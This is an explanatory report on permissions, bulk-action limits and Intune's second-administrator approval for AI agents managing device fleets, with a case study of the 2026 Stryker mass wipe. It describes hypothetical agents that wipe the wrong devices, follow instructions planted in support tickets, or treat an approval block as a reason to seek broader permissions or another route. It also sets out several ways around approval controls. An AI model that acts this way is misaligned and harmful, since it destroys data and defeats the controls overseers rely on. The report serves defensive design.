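# Role-based permissions and bulk-action limits for AI agents in device management and fleet safety

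## What roles, approvals and volume limits do

Organisations use device management software to configure, lock, update and erase their computers and phones remotely. A company with several thousand laptops manages them from one web console, and a haulage firm uses a similar console to track its lorries and send them commands. Organisations now also connect these consoles to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools or software interfaces. The damage a mistaken or malicious command can do depends largely on controls that predate these agents. Roles determine who may take which actions, approval requirements hold an action until an authorised person accepts it, and volume limits cap how many targets an actor may affect in one command or within a set time. Most of the large fleet incidents so far came from human attackers, as at the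 medical-technology company Stryker in March 2026, or from ordinary software faults, not from AI agents.

### From one command to a whole fleet

In a device-management console, an administrator selects enrolled devices from a list, chooses an action and confirms it. Each device carries out the command once it has an internet connection. Microsoft lists actions for Intune, its device-management product, that range from locating a device on a map or restarting it to a wipe, which erases the device and returns it to its factory state. A wipe takes precedence, so a device with both a restart and a wipe pending carries out only the wipe.

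A bulk action in the console is one command, or a rapid series of them, that affects many devices, vehicles or records. Most bulk actions in Intune accept up to 100 devices at once, according to Microsoft's *Use bulk device actions*. A school might use a bulk action to reset its pupils' laptops at the end of the year. A policy assigned to a group can affect more devices, because it applies to every member, and Intune has a ready-made group that contains all devices.

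Software can send the same commands through a programming interface instead of the console, as AI agents normally do. Microsoft's reference for the wipe command shows one device per request, so a program needs only a loop to work through a list of 5,000 devices. The reference states no cap on the number of requests, though one could exist elsewhere in the service. A person at the console would have to submit fifty batches of 100 and could notice a problem at each one.

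### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can call the interface either with delegated access, using the identity and permissions of a signed-in person, or with app-only access, using its own identity with no person signed in. In Microsoft's example, an application with delegated permission to read all files can open only the files that the signed-in user can open, while one with app-only permission can open every file in the organisation.

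The wipe command accepts both delegated and app-only access. An agent that uses delegated access to help a technician in one branch office can erase only what that technician could erase. With app-only access, no technician's permissions limit the agent. Microsoft explains that an administrator must consent to app-only permissions, but that consent grants a standing power and doesn't approve the erasure of any particular phone.

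Delegated access is therefore the narrower choice, but it suits some work badly. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* calls it a poor choice for automation that must run without a signed-in user, which would include an agent that handles reports of stolen phones at three in the morning. Engineers at Microsoft had the same problem with a system for network equipment, described in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026). An agent in that system can do only what the delegating person's permissions, the agent's own limits and the circumstances of the task all allow. This requires the person to have an active session, which the engineers list as a weakness for incidents outside working hours.

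Some platforms limit the roles and permissions that an agent's own identity can hold. Microsoft does this in Entra Agent ID, its identity system for AI agents, on the grounds that agents work quickly and at scale, while many powerful administrative functions were designed for careful human use. Agents cannot hold the Global Administrator role, and the Intune Administrator role, which allows changes to everything in Intune, is not on the list of roles open to them. As of January 2026, Microsoft's list of permissions blocked for agents did not include the one for wiping devices, but its absence does not establish that an agent can obtain it.

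### Four questions about one lost phone

Role-based access control (RBAC) means granting permissions to named roles, and assigning those roles to people or software, instead of granting each permission individually. It determines which actions an actor may take. A permission system for a fleet must also specify which targets the actor may act on, how many it may act on within a given time, and whose approval it needs.

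Suppose an employee loses a phone and asks the company's support agent to erase it. The agent uses access delegated by a technician who holds Intune's Help Desk Operator role. Microsoft lists that role as one that can wipe a device, so the action is allowed.

Which devices the agent may erase depends on its role's scope, the set of devices, vehicles or people on which the role may act. Microsoft explains that an Intune administrator can use a role's permissions on every user and device in the groups named in the role assignment. If the assignment covers all devices, the agent can erase the finance director's laptop as well as the lost phone. Scope also tends to widen unnoticed, because a technician who belongs to several groups gets the permissions of all of them, and Microsoft offers no way to deny a specific one. Intune's scope tags, labels that restrict what an administrator can see, help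 only where someone has applied them. Microsoft notes that an administrator without tags can see everything.

A role of this kind also doesn't limit how many wipes the agent can perform or how quickly, so the same permission allows one wipe or 5,000.

Consent is the hardest of the four to determine in the example. The employee asked for an erasure and the technician's sign-in made it possible, but neither of them necessarily saw which device the agent picked. With an approval requirement, a person would see the specific request. Intune can require second-person approval for wipes, which means the approver cannot be the person who made the request.

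Suppose the agent searches for the employee's name and finds four devices: an old phone, the current phone, a tablet and a laptop. It concludes that a thief may have taken everything and wipes all four. Its role and scope permit each wipe. A volume limit of one device per task would have prevented three of the wipes, but the agent might still have wiped the wrong device. An approver could have caught the mistake if the request showed recognisable details, such as each device's model and when it was last used.

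Malik and colleagues describe a system that checks every request at five levels and blocks it if it fails at any of them. The first level covers access to the platform, the second access to the tool, and the third access to each function within the tool, so an agent may be able to read a device's details but not change its configuration. The fourth covers the values in the request and can exclude, for example, any environment whose name begins with "prod". The fifth concerns the circumstances of the request, and a sample rule allows an action only during an active incident and on at most ten devices. The engineers found that function-level permission was not enough even for reading, because an agent that can query devices without further restriction can list the entire network. The performance figures in the paper are the company's own, so the design is more useful here than the results.

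### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if the organisation can restore the earlier state without losing anything or spending too much money or effort. A restart is reversible, and so is a lock that an administrator can lift. A wipe is irreversible for any data without a backup, though the device itself can usually go back into service.

A command's name does not always show whether it erases data or only resets settings. On Windows, Intune's wipe has three variants. One keeps the user's data and accounts. Another deletes them and tries to roll back if it is interrupted. The third continues even if the device loses power and overwrites the free space, and Microsoft warns that it can leave some devices unable to start again. The role permission is called "Wipe" for all three, so a rule that treats erasing data differently from resetting settings has to check the options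 in the request.

An agent with read access can do harm without changing anything on a device. If it can locate every phone in a company, for example, those locations could leak, and nobody can take back information once it has left the organisation. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the risk of read access, which is mainly data theft, from the risks of write access, which are lasting changes and impersonation.

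Reversibility also has to be weighed together with the size of the damage, which is the second dimension *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses to classify actions. Locking one laptop by mistake leads to a call to the help desk, but locking 5,000 can stop a company for a day, even though each lock is reversible. If immobilising a lorry causes a crash, an operator can re-enable the lorry but cannot undo the crash.

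### Why an instruction is not a limit

Whoever sets up an agent can write in its prompt that it must never wipe more than one device. The model will usually comply, but it produces its next step from that instruction together with all the other text it has been given, including the user's request and everything the agent has read since. When the limit is set on the server, the service checks each request against it and rejects any that breaks it, whatever text led the model to send the request.

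According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that varies with the input and the context. An instruction in a prompt is unlikely to give a stronger one. Attackers can also lower that probability. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national cyber agencies, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A support ticket could carry an instruction to wipe devices in the same way. In tests reported in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), none of several defences placed in the prompt held across all the models.

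Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and examines which limits would still hold in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. A Kubernetes role can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but it cannot also forbid the agent from setting the number to zero, which would switch the program off. A second rule on the server, which inspects the content of each request, can block that change. The rule holds even if the agent uses a stolen credential to bypass its usual gateway, because the server applies it to every request from that identity. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, but this point follows from where the check is applied and does not need an experiment.

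The agent's own software sits between the prompt and the server, and it can pause to ask the user before a command runs. This enforces approval only while every command passes through that software and the agent cannot change its settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, addresses the second condition. The platform's coding agents may edit files in the user's project folders freely, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, since a write to their own configuration could alter their permissions.

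Commercial products often have looser controls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and also examined five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tended to offer AI-based guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix instead recommends enforcing an agent's limits through the roles and permissions of the user account it runs under.

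Even an enforced limit covers only what someone thought to include. A cap of ten devices still allows ten mistaken wipes, and an attacker who takes over an administrator account with enough permissions may be able to raise the cap.

### The usual permission tiers

Designers commonly sort an agent's actions into tiers and attach stricter conditions to the higher ones. Published schemes differ in how many tiers they use and what they call them. Five tiers cover most fleet actions.

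| Tier | Example | What the system still has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Read | List laptops that lack an update | Whose data and locations the agent sees |
| Propose | Draft a wipe request for a technician | Whether the request names its targets clearly |
| Act on one target | Restart one laptop | Scope, and how often the agent repeats the action |
| Act on many | Change a setting for a whole department | Number per command and per hour; a small trial group first |
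| Irreversible action | Wipe a phone | Approval of the specific device and options |

The two lowest tiers are the least contested. *PegasusAI Studio* lets agents read without approval. At the lowest of its three settings, an agent only answers questions and proposes changes for the user to apply. At the middle setting, it makes changes itself, with confirmation for the riskier ones. The platform has not moved any class of action to the highest setting, autopilot. Malik and colleagues are stricter about changes. Their agents have read access to the network equipment, and when one identifies a repair, it hands the work to a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that people have already reviewed and tested.

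Approval can also work differently at different risk tiers. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), routine reversible actions go ahead at once. Medium-risk actions trigger a notification and go ahead unless the user cancels within a short window, such as 30 seconds. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for an explicit decision. The timeout rule in the middle tier treats silence as consent. That may be reasonable for a draft email, but it would let a device wipe proceed while the administrator was away.

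*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's independence from its permission to act. Its scale runs from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it acts and also delegates authority to other agents. For example, an A2 agent may take part in wiping devices, but each wipe needs human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation. Delegation at A4 weakens per-agent volume limits, because an agent capped at ten devices could pass work to twenty others with a cap of ten each.

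None of these scales has a separate tier for actions on many targets, and a fleet needs one. An agent can easily move from acting on one device to acting on many by accident. If it restarts one laptop every second, each request looks like an action on a single device, and the service can detect the pattern only by counting across requests. The right limit also depends on the action, which is why VMware's guidance for an older version of its console suggested a high maximum for asking devices to report in and a low one for wipes.

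The lost phone is hard to place on such a ladder because erasing it affects only one device but cannot be undone. Waiting for approval is also risky, since a thief may be reading the data in the meantime. One solution is for the agent to lock the phone at once, which an administrator can undo, and ask a person to approve the wipe. If nobody answers, the phone stays locked.

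## The Stryker device wipe of March 2026

Stryker makes surgical tools, orthopaedic implants and hospital beds, and employs more than 53,000 people. On 11 March 2026 an attacker erased laptops and phones across the company by sending wipe commands through Intune, the software Stryker used to manage them. Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility. Nobody has described an AI agent taking part in the attack. The incident matters here because the attacker sent an irreversible command to a whole fleet through an ordinary administrative tool, and because the US government responded by recommending that a second person approve such commands.

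### From an administrator account to the wipe

Only an anonymous source has described how the attacker gained control. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, in Security Affairs, relayed a BleepingComputer report in which the source said the attacker compromised an administrator account and created a new Global Administrator account. Global Administrator is the most powerful role in Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's accounts, sign-ins and roles. *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, in TechRadar, described the first account as an Intune administrator's. Either way, the attacker must have been able to assign the Global Administrator role before creating the new account. The published reports do not explain how the attacker got into the first account.

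According to BleepingComputer's source, the attacker then used Intune's wipe command to erase nearly 80,000 devices between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC, which was 1 to 4 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan. *Stryker taken down by Iran linked wiper attack*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites employees in the United States, Ireland, Costa Rica and Australia who reported losing the contents of their Windows and mobile devices "in the middle of the night". That timing cannot be right for Australia, where it was afternoon and early evening, but the reports support the source's account that devices were erased.

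If the source's figures are right, the attacker erased more than 400 devices a minute. A person working through the console in batches of 100 would have had to submit a batch every 13 or 14 seconds for three hours. It seems more likely that the attacker used a program that called Intune's API, though neither Stryker nor its investigators have described the method.

The best evidence that the attacker used Intune is a letter Stryker (2026) sent to customers on 16 March. In the letter, signed by chief executive Kevin Lobo, the company wrote that the attacker had used Intune to wipe its "internal virtual infrastructure", which left laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable. It did not say how many devices were affected or how the attacker got in. The mention of servers is puzzling, because organisations use Intune mainly for laptops and phones. The attacker may have used other means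 against the servers, but Stryker has not explained this.

### Orders, factories and operations

Stryker described the disruption day by day in its *Customer Updates* (2026). On 12 March it reported problems with order processing, manufacturing and shipping. It could see orders placed before the attack but could not ship them until its systems were communicating again, and staff had to examine later orders separately. By 16 March sales representatives were arranging some replacement supplies through manual ordering. Britain's National Health Service also set up an interim ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

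On 19 March Stryker acknowledged that hospitals had rescheduled some operations planned for that week because of late shipments of personalised implants. The attack did not affect the company's medical products, which it said remained safe to use. Stryker had heard that some hospitals or their software suppliers might have stopped sending data through LIFENET, one of its connected services, although LIFENET was working normally.

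Recovery took much longer than the wipe. Stryker hired Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, and asked Microsoft to help restore its identity systems. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 (2026), in *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment*, reported on 20 March that it had found no unauthorised activity since the day of the attack. At the time, Stryker was rebuilding damaged systems or restoring them from backups that predated the known period of compromise. It kept the remaining systems off the network until it could do the same for them. Besides restoring data from backups, staff had to get the machines working again and make sure that the attacker could not return.

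Manufacturing was fully operational by the week of 1 April, according to MarketBeat's *Stryker (NYSE:SYK) Releases Earnings Results, Misses Expectations By $0.38 EPS* (2026). The disruption from the three hours of wipe commands therefore lasted about three weeks.

### What the attack cost

On 9 April, Stryker announced that the attack had materially affected its operations and first-quarter results. It repeated this in its *2026 First Quarter Form 10-Q*, the quarterly report it filed on 11 May, and added that its investigation was still open.

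The results section of the same *Form 10-Q* shows that gross profit fell from 63.8% of sales to 63.3%, mainly because production stood idle after the attack. Higher manufacturing and supply-chain costs reduced the margin by two percentage points, or about $120 million on the quarter's $6.02 billion in sales, but other changes offset most of this. The $120 million is only a rough guide to the attack's cost, because it includes other manufacturing costs and leaves out delayed sales and the investigation.

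Adjusted earnings, which exclude items such as acquisition costs, fell 8.5% to $2.60 a share. MarketBeat reported that analysts had expected $2.98. Stryker's managers also blamed tariffs and higher interest costs for the weak quarter. They expected to recover most of the lost sales over the rest of 2026 and kept their full-year forecast of 8% to 9.5% organic sales growth. In *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance*, Newmarker (2026) quoted Lobo as saying that the attack had "meaningfully impacted" growth.

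When Stryker (2026) published its third-quarter results on 29 October, its growth forecast for the year was down to between 6.5% and 7%. The company did not attribute the change to the attack, which it mentioned only in a list of risks. It also gave no figure for the attack's cost. The weaker forecast is therefore poor evidence of lasting damage from the wipe.

### 80,000 devices or 200,000

Handala claimed to have wiped far more devices than BleepingComputer's source reported. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, the group said it had wiped over 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, taken 50 terabytes of data and forced offices in 79 countries to close. Attackers have a reason to exaggerate, and neither Stryker, in its letter and customer updates, nor Unit 42, in its own letter, confirmed any of these numbers.

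Handala's figure of 200,000 wiped systems would mean nearly four per employee, while 80,000 would mean about one and a half. The lower figure fits better with a wipe that mainly hit laptops and phones. But a company with many servers and shared machines could have four systems per employee, so the ratio does not disprove Handala's claim.

Some news outlets repeated the attackers' number as fact. MyNorthwest, citing cybersecurity experts, reported that the group had wiped more than 200,000 devices. Cybersecurity Dive wrote only of "thousands". *Stryker breach analysis*, by the security company SlashID, attributed the larger figure to Handala and the smaller one to an anonymous source in the press.

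The smaller number is also weakly supported, since it comes from one unnamed BleepingComputer source. Mishcon de Reya noted that a separate unnamed source told KrebsOnSecurity, the site of security journalist Brian Krebs, that the attackers appeared to have sent a wipe command to all connected devices through Intune. This supports the reported method but not the device count. Nearly 80,000 is the best available estimate, and Stryker has not confirmed it.

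### The malicious file

Stryker at first reported no sign of malware, and headlines described the attack as malware-free. The company corrected this on 23 March in its customer updates and in a *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. With help from Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, it had found that the attacker used a malicious file to run commands and hide activity inside its systems. The file could not spread within or beyond Stryker's network. Unit 42 had already mentioned neutralising suspected malicious programs and unauthorised means of keeping access in its letter of 20 March.

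The discovery of the malicious file is compatible with a wipe through Intune, because an attacker can erase devices with a legitimate tool and use a malicious program to conceal the preparations. Neither Stryker nor Unit 42 has said which activity the file concealed, so it is unclear whether Stryker's administrators could have seen the new account or the first wipe commands in their logs.

Some later accounts treat Intune's role as unconfirmed or attribute it only to press reports. One reason is that Stryker named Intune in its letter of 16 March but not in its customer updates or its filing of 23 March. Unit 42 did not name it either. A reader who missed the letter could reasonably conclude that Stryker had never confirmed the method.

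The letter also contained the malware statement that Stryker later corrected, which gives some reason to doubt its other details. In the filing, Stryker said the disruption had affected its corporate network "including but not limited to the Microsoft environment", and that new updates on its website would supersede earlier ones there. But Stryker did not withdraw its statement that the attacker had used Intune, and nothing it published on 23 March contradicts that statement. The use of Intune is therefore better supported than the number of devices or the reported route through a new Global Administrator account.

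### CISA's three recommendations

On 18 March CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, urged organisations to strengthen the security of their device-management software. Stryker and Microsoft both contributed to the alert. CISA referred readers to Microsoft's newly released advice on Intune and explained that the same principles apply to other products. It made three recommendations:

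- Give each administrative role only the permissions that its daily work requires, including limits on the users and devices it can affect.
- Require multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, such as a hardware security key that won't work on a fake sign-in page, and control privileged accounts more tightly.
- Turn on Multi Admin Approval, Intune's form of second-person approval, for sensitive actions such as wipes and for changes to applications, scripts, roles and settings.

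If the attacker got in by phishing, which Stryker has not confirmed, stronger sign-in checks could have protected the first account. Narrower roles could have reduced what the attacker was able to do with it. A Help Desk Operator can wipe devices, so an attacker might do similar damage with a help-desk account whose scope covered the whole company. Researchers at the security company Halcyon, cited in TechTarget's *News brief*, said that an attack like this would require Intune administrator or Global Administrator privileges, which may understate the risk. An organisation that follows CISA's first recommendation therefore has to check the scope of its junior roles as well as the number of its senior administrators.

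CISA did not recommend limiting how many devices an administrator can wipe within a given time. Yet the compromised account led to a company-wide failure because the attacker used it to wipe so many devices. A limit that the attacker could not change would have reduced the damage even if every other control had failed.

### Would a second approver have stopped the wipe?

Stryker has not disclosed whether wipes required a second person's approval, and neither CISA nor Unit 42 described the company's settings. CISA addressed its third recommendation to US organisations in general, so the recommendation doesn't show that Stryker had the feature turned off. The common claim that a second approver would have prevented the attack is therefore unconfirmed.

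The claim is most plausible for an attacker with a single, limited Intune account. If Stryker had required approval, that attacker could still have requested thousands of wipes, but Intune would have held them until another administrator approved them. It was the middle of the night in Michigan, and an administrator who woke to a list of unexplained requests would have had good reason to reject them and investigate.

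An attacker with a Global Administrator account would have had more options. The published accounts do not show that the attacker tried any of the following, so these possibilities are inferences from the breadth of the role:

- The attacker might have created a second administrator account and used it to approve requests from the first. CISA recommended approval by "a second administrative account", and two accounts do not guarantee two people. BleepingComputer's source had the attacker creating one new account already.
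- The attacker might have switched off the approval requirement, or added an account to the group of approvers. CISA's advice to require approval for role changes as well is a partial answer. But an organisation assigns the Global Administrator role in Entra ID, outside Intune, so a rule inside Intune might not have prevented the attacker from creating the new account.
- The attacker might have avoided the wipe command and used Intune to send every laptop a script that deleted its files. An approval rule that covered only wipes would have missed this, which is a good reason for CISA to have included scripts and applications.

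Even then, approval might have helped, because each way around it requires extra steps that give the organisation's security staff more chances to notice the attack. How much it would have helped at Stryker depends on whether anyone was watching at one in the morning and on what the malicious file concealed.

The claim is therefore too strong as usually stated. Approval would probably have stopped an attacker who controlled one limited account, but it might only have delayed an attacker who could create administrators. An approval system could withstand a compromised Global Administrator only if no single account could appoint approvers or change the approval rules. The approver would also need a sign-in method that the attacker could not reset.

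### What carries over to AI agents

The attackers were people, and the evidence does not suggest that an AI agent chose the targets or sent the commands. Stryker's quarterly report mentioned generative AI as something criminals might use for phishing in general, but did not connect AI with this attack. The incident therefore provides no evidence about how often agents make dangerous mistakes.

The Stryker wipe is better evidence of how quickly an agent with a broad role and scope could do damage by mistake. At the reported rate, an administrator who noticed after ten minutes would already have lost more than 4,000 devices.

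An agent making an ordinary mistake would behave differently from the attacker. According to BleepingComputer's source, the attacker gained extra privileges before the wipe, and Stryker found that the attacker had hidden activity. An agent that misunderstands a request normally has no reason to do either. It would send the wipe request under its existing permissions and wait for an answer. Requiring a second person's approval should therefore work better against such a mistake than against a determined attacker, as long as the agent cannot approve its own requests or use the approver's account.

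An agent under an attacker's control is closer to the Stryker case, though an attacker who takes control through hidden instructions in a support ticket would not automatically gain more permissions than the agent had. Microsoft bars agents from holding the Global Administrator role, which helps, but the ban covers only an agent's own identity. An agent using delegated access from a signed-in Global Administrator may still be able to use much of that person's authority. An organisation can reduce this risk by having administrators use a separate, limited account whenever they work with an agent.

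## A second administrator for device wipes in Microsoft Intune

Once an organisation turns on Multi Admin Approval for wipes, an administrator who tries to erase a device only creates a request, and Intune doesn't wipe the device until a different administrator approves it. Microsoft presents the feature as protection against a compromised administrator account. It can also catch mistakes, such as picking the wrong laptop from a list.

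The feature predates the attack on Stryker. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) recommended it for changes to apps and scripts, and warned that it would cause delays and that a badly chosen approver could let unauthorised changes through. Microsoft (2025) then extended it to wipes, though a customer on the May 2025 release was still waiting for the option. Petri's *Microsoft Intune Expands Policy Approvals and Analytics for Stronger Device Governance* reports that Microsoft added configuration and compliance policies in early 2026.

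On 14 March 2026, three days after the attack, Microsoft (2026) published security guidance for Intune with the same three recommendations that CISA made four days later. Microsoft suggested requiring second approvals first for wipes, scripts and changes to Intune roles. It also advised organisations to decide in advance who may approve requests and how quickly they must respond, and to write an emergency procedure that includes a review after each use.

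### The access policy and its three roles

To turn approval on, an organisation creates an access policy. The policy covers one type of change, such as device wipes, and names the group whose members can approve it. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes three roles:

- The policy manager creates and edits access policies. Microsoft recommends a custom role with only those permissions, because the Intune Administrator role allows much more.
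- The approver accepts or rejects requests. This person must belong to the policy's approver group and have permission to read the type of resource in question.
- The requester needs the ordinary permission for the action. A technician who lacks the wipe permission cannot even request a wipe.

Creating a policy also takes two people. One administrator drafts it, another approves it, and the first then puts it into effect.

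Nobody can approve their own request, including members of the approver group, Global Administrators and Intune Administrators. Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, points out that a Global Administrator can still get around this rule with a second account, the weakness already noted in the Stryker case.

### From request to wipe

petervanderwoude.nl's *Preventing accidental device wipe with multiple administrative approval in Microsoft Intune* follows a single wipe through the console. The requester selects the device, chooses "Wipe" and ticks the required boxes. The requester must also enter a business justification before pressing a button labelled "Request for Wipe". An approver then opens the request, adds a note and approves it.

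After approval, the requester has to go back to the request and select "Complete" before the wipe starts. This gives them a last chance to stop, for example if the lost phone has turned up. Patch My PC, which sells software for keeping applications up to date, welcomes the extra step as a way to slow down risky changes. But a wipe can also stall at this point. Microsoft requires the same account to submit and complete the request, so if the requester's shift has ended, a colleague would have to start again. Stripe, the payments company, instead lets an approved action go ahead automatically, according to its *Set up two-party approvals*.

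If nobody acts on a wipe request within three days, it expires without wiping the device, and the requester must submit it again. Multi Admin Approval doesn't cover locking, so a technician or an agent with the right permission can still lock a lost phone while the wipe request is pending.

### What approval can protect

Microsoft lists these types of change:

- wiping a device, retiring it (which removes the organisation's data and management) or deleting it from Intune
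- deploying apps
- deploying scripts to Windows devices
- configuration policies made in Intune's settings catalogue, and compliance policies
- Intune roles and their assignments
- device categories, under the name "tenant configuration"
- the access policies themselves.

Each type needs its own policy, and approval is off until an organisation creates one. Reinhard advises protecting every available type, since an attacker who cannot wipe devices may try retiring them instead.

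Some destructive actions are not on the list. In March 2026 a customer complained on Microsoft's community site that no policy covered Autopilot Reset, which prepares a Windows computer for a new user and removes the previous user's files. The customer argued that resetting many computers this way could do as much damage as a bulk wipe. A Microsoft employee thanked the customer for the feedback but did not promise a change. The complaint is fair, because Intune offers Autopilot Reset as a bulk action alongside wipes.

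Scripts for Macs may be another gap, because Intune can send them but Microsoft's description covers only Windows scripts. An organisation with many Macs should test whether a script that deletes files on a Mac needs a second approval.

### App-only access before June 2026

Until June 2026, Multi Admin Approval applied only when a person was signed in. It covered changes in the console and calls made with a person's credentials to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Intune and other Microsoft services. Software with app-only access bypassed it. In April, Reinhard called this "the big one" among the feature's gaps, since such software could wipe devices without approval if it had the right permissions. He explained that the gap was deliberate, because approval checked only user identities.

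An AI agent running under its own identity would have bypassed the control in the same way. Administrators could easily have missed this, because Microsoft's March guidance described approval as covering both console actions and "actions performed through Intune APIs". Approval covered API calls only when they were made for a signed-in person.

Some vendors treated the gap as an advantage. ManageEngine assured customers in *Why is Patch Connect Plus not impacted by MAA?* that its update tool could keep creating and changing apps because it bypassed approval. On 26 March 2026, a change at Microsoft unexpectedly made such tools subject to approval, and their updates began to fail. Microsoft released a fix, but some customers still had problems in April. ManageEngine reported that some had removed their approval policy for apps to restore updates, which also removed the protection against a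 compromised administrator.

Microsoft then made the change deliberately. According to Patch My PC's timeline, Microsoft briefly documented it in early June, withdrew the text, and announced the finished version in the week of 22 June. Intune now also holds app-only calls that would change something an access policy protects. Reinhard (2026) considers the gap closed in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls*.

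### How software asks for approval

Microsoft describes an exchange of four steps:

1. The application sends its request with a justification in a header, a labelled field that accompanies a web request. The text must be in Base64, an encoding that represents data in plain characters.
2. Intune refuses the request with a 403 reply, the standard web code for "forbidden". The reply contains the error "ApprovalRequired" and a code that identifies the request.
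3. A person in the approver group decides in the Intune console. Meanwhile, the application can use the code to check whether the request is waiting, approved, rejected or cancelled.
4. After approval, the application sends the original request again, with the approval code in place of the justification. Intune then carries it out.

An application that leaves out the justification gets a different error, and no request reaches the approver. Patch My PC showed this with a test program that used app-only access to publish an app. The program uploaded the app's files, but Intune rejected the final update because the justification was missing. An agent could likewise leave a task half finished if Intune blocks a later step, though a wipe doesn't carry this risk because it is a single call.

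The 403 reply could also mislead an agent into asking for broader permissions or looking for another way to erase the device, because software usually receives that code when it lacks permission. Developers should make the agent recognise "ApprovalRequired" and wait. Writing the waiting and resubmission into ordinary code is safer than leaving them to the language model.

Microsoft's worked example creates a script, and Patch My PC's test updated an app. Neither demonstrates the exchange for a wipe, though Microsoft includes device actions among the calls that Intune now holds for approval. Microsoft also doesn't explain what happens if the second request differs from the first, for example if an agent gets approval to wipe one phone and then attaches the code to a request to wipe another. Approval offers little protection unless Intune rejects that second request, so an organisation should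 test this before relying on it.

Approval applies only to calls that change something, so an agent can still read device records without it.

Only an administrator who signs in interactively, not an application, can approve or reject requests, so an agent using its own identity can't approve its own wipe request. This restriction may not stop an agent that controls a browser where an approver is already signed in, because the agent would be acting through the approver's account. Organisations should keep agents out of approvers' sessions. A human approver may still get advice from an AI agent. For example, Microsoft's Change Review Agent makes suggestions on Windows script requests.

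The approver should also be somewhat suspicious of a justification written by an agent. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its justification will probably contain the same mistake. If an attacker has planted instructions in a support ticket, the justification may repeat the attacker's story. The approver needs to check the device's record and the original ticket as well.

### Applications that skip approval

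An administrator can exempt an application by adding it to an access policy's list of exclusions, and a second administrator must approve the change. Microsoft offers exclusions for software that an organisation cannot update immediately, but some are likely to be permanent. Reinhard notes that a fully unattended process cannot approve its own requests, and considers an exclusion the more realistic choice for much of this automation.

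Vendors of update software recommend excluding their own products from the approval requirement. This serves their interests, but their argument is reasonable. Patch My PC warns that waiting for a person to approve every routine update can leave known security holes open for longer. In its test, an update that had failed went through after the company excluded its own service from approval for apps.

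An exclusion also gives an attacker a way around the second administrator. Someone who steals the update tool's credentials could publish a harmful app to every computer the tool serves, and that app could delete files without using the wipe command. Reinhard therefore advises keeping the exclusion list short and protecting excluded applications as carefully as privileged accounts.

The exclusion applies to only one policy, which limits the damage somewhat. A tool exempt from approval for apps still needs approval for wipes if the organisation has a separate policy for them. It also needs permission to wipe devices, which an update tool has no reason to hold.

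The case for excluding an AI agent is much weaker. An update tool repeats a fixed process that an organisation can review in advance, whereas an agent may choose its target after reading a support ticket. If the agent's wipes don't need approval, nobody checks that choice. An organisation that needs both the tool and the agent could give them separate identities and exclude only the tool.

It is less clear whether an organisation can exclude people from the approval requirement. Microsoft states that exclusions cover only app-only calls and that signed-in administrators still need approval. But Patch My PC noticed a setting for excluding users, whose description mentioned calls made with their credentials. If that setting works as described, an agent with delegated access from an excluded user would skip approval too. Administrators should look for such exclusions when they review a policy.

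Other companies handle automation differently. Google (2025) introduced approval for exports from Vault, its service for retaining and searching an organisation's records, but exports that software starts through the programming interface do not require it. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* describes separate approvals for some other actions that software performs. The security company North Pole Security lets customers decide whether requests made with an API key, a credential for software, need approval. Stripe can require approval for certain actions only if they come from a key labelled as belonging to an agent. Intune's exchange treats an AI agent like any other application, so administrators have to distinguish agents from other applications themselves.

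### Missed requests and lockouts

An approver may not know that a request exists because, according to Microsoft's documentation, Intune sends no notification when someone creates a request or when its status changes. Microsoft advises requesters to contact an approver directly about urgent requests. In March 2026, a Microsoft employee wrote on the company's community site that it was investigating notifications. As of August, Plentics' *Intune Multi Admin Approval* reported that the feature still sent no emails.

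Reinhard suggests building the missing notification with Microsoft's automation tools, which can monitor Intune's audit log and post a message in Teams when a request appears. If an agent works at night, the message would have to reach someone on duty. The agent could also send its own alert, but an organisation shouldn't rely on that alone, since a faulty agent might not send it.

Because requests expire after three days, a wipe request made on Friday evening before a long weekend can expire on Monday evening, before the approver is back at work. The December 2025 version of Microsoft's *Use Access policies to require Multi Admin Approval* gave a limit of 30 days, and Reinhard repeated that figure in April 2026, but by May the documentation gave three. A shorter limit does prevent an old approval from triggering a wipe weeks later, when the device may belong to someone else.

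Sometimes an approver can't find the request. Hoang (2025), in *Multi Admin Approval request for delete a device will not show up*, reported that approvers with a custom role could see requests to wipe or retire devices but only some requests to delete them. The missing requests sat for three days, and the people who submitted them couldn't see them to cancel them. An Intune Administrator could see them all. This is one user's report, but it's a good reason to test each action with the actual approvers' accounts.

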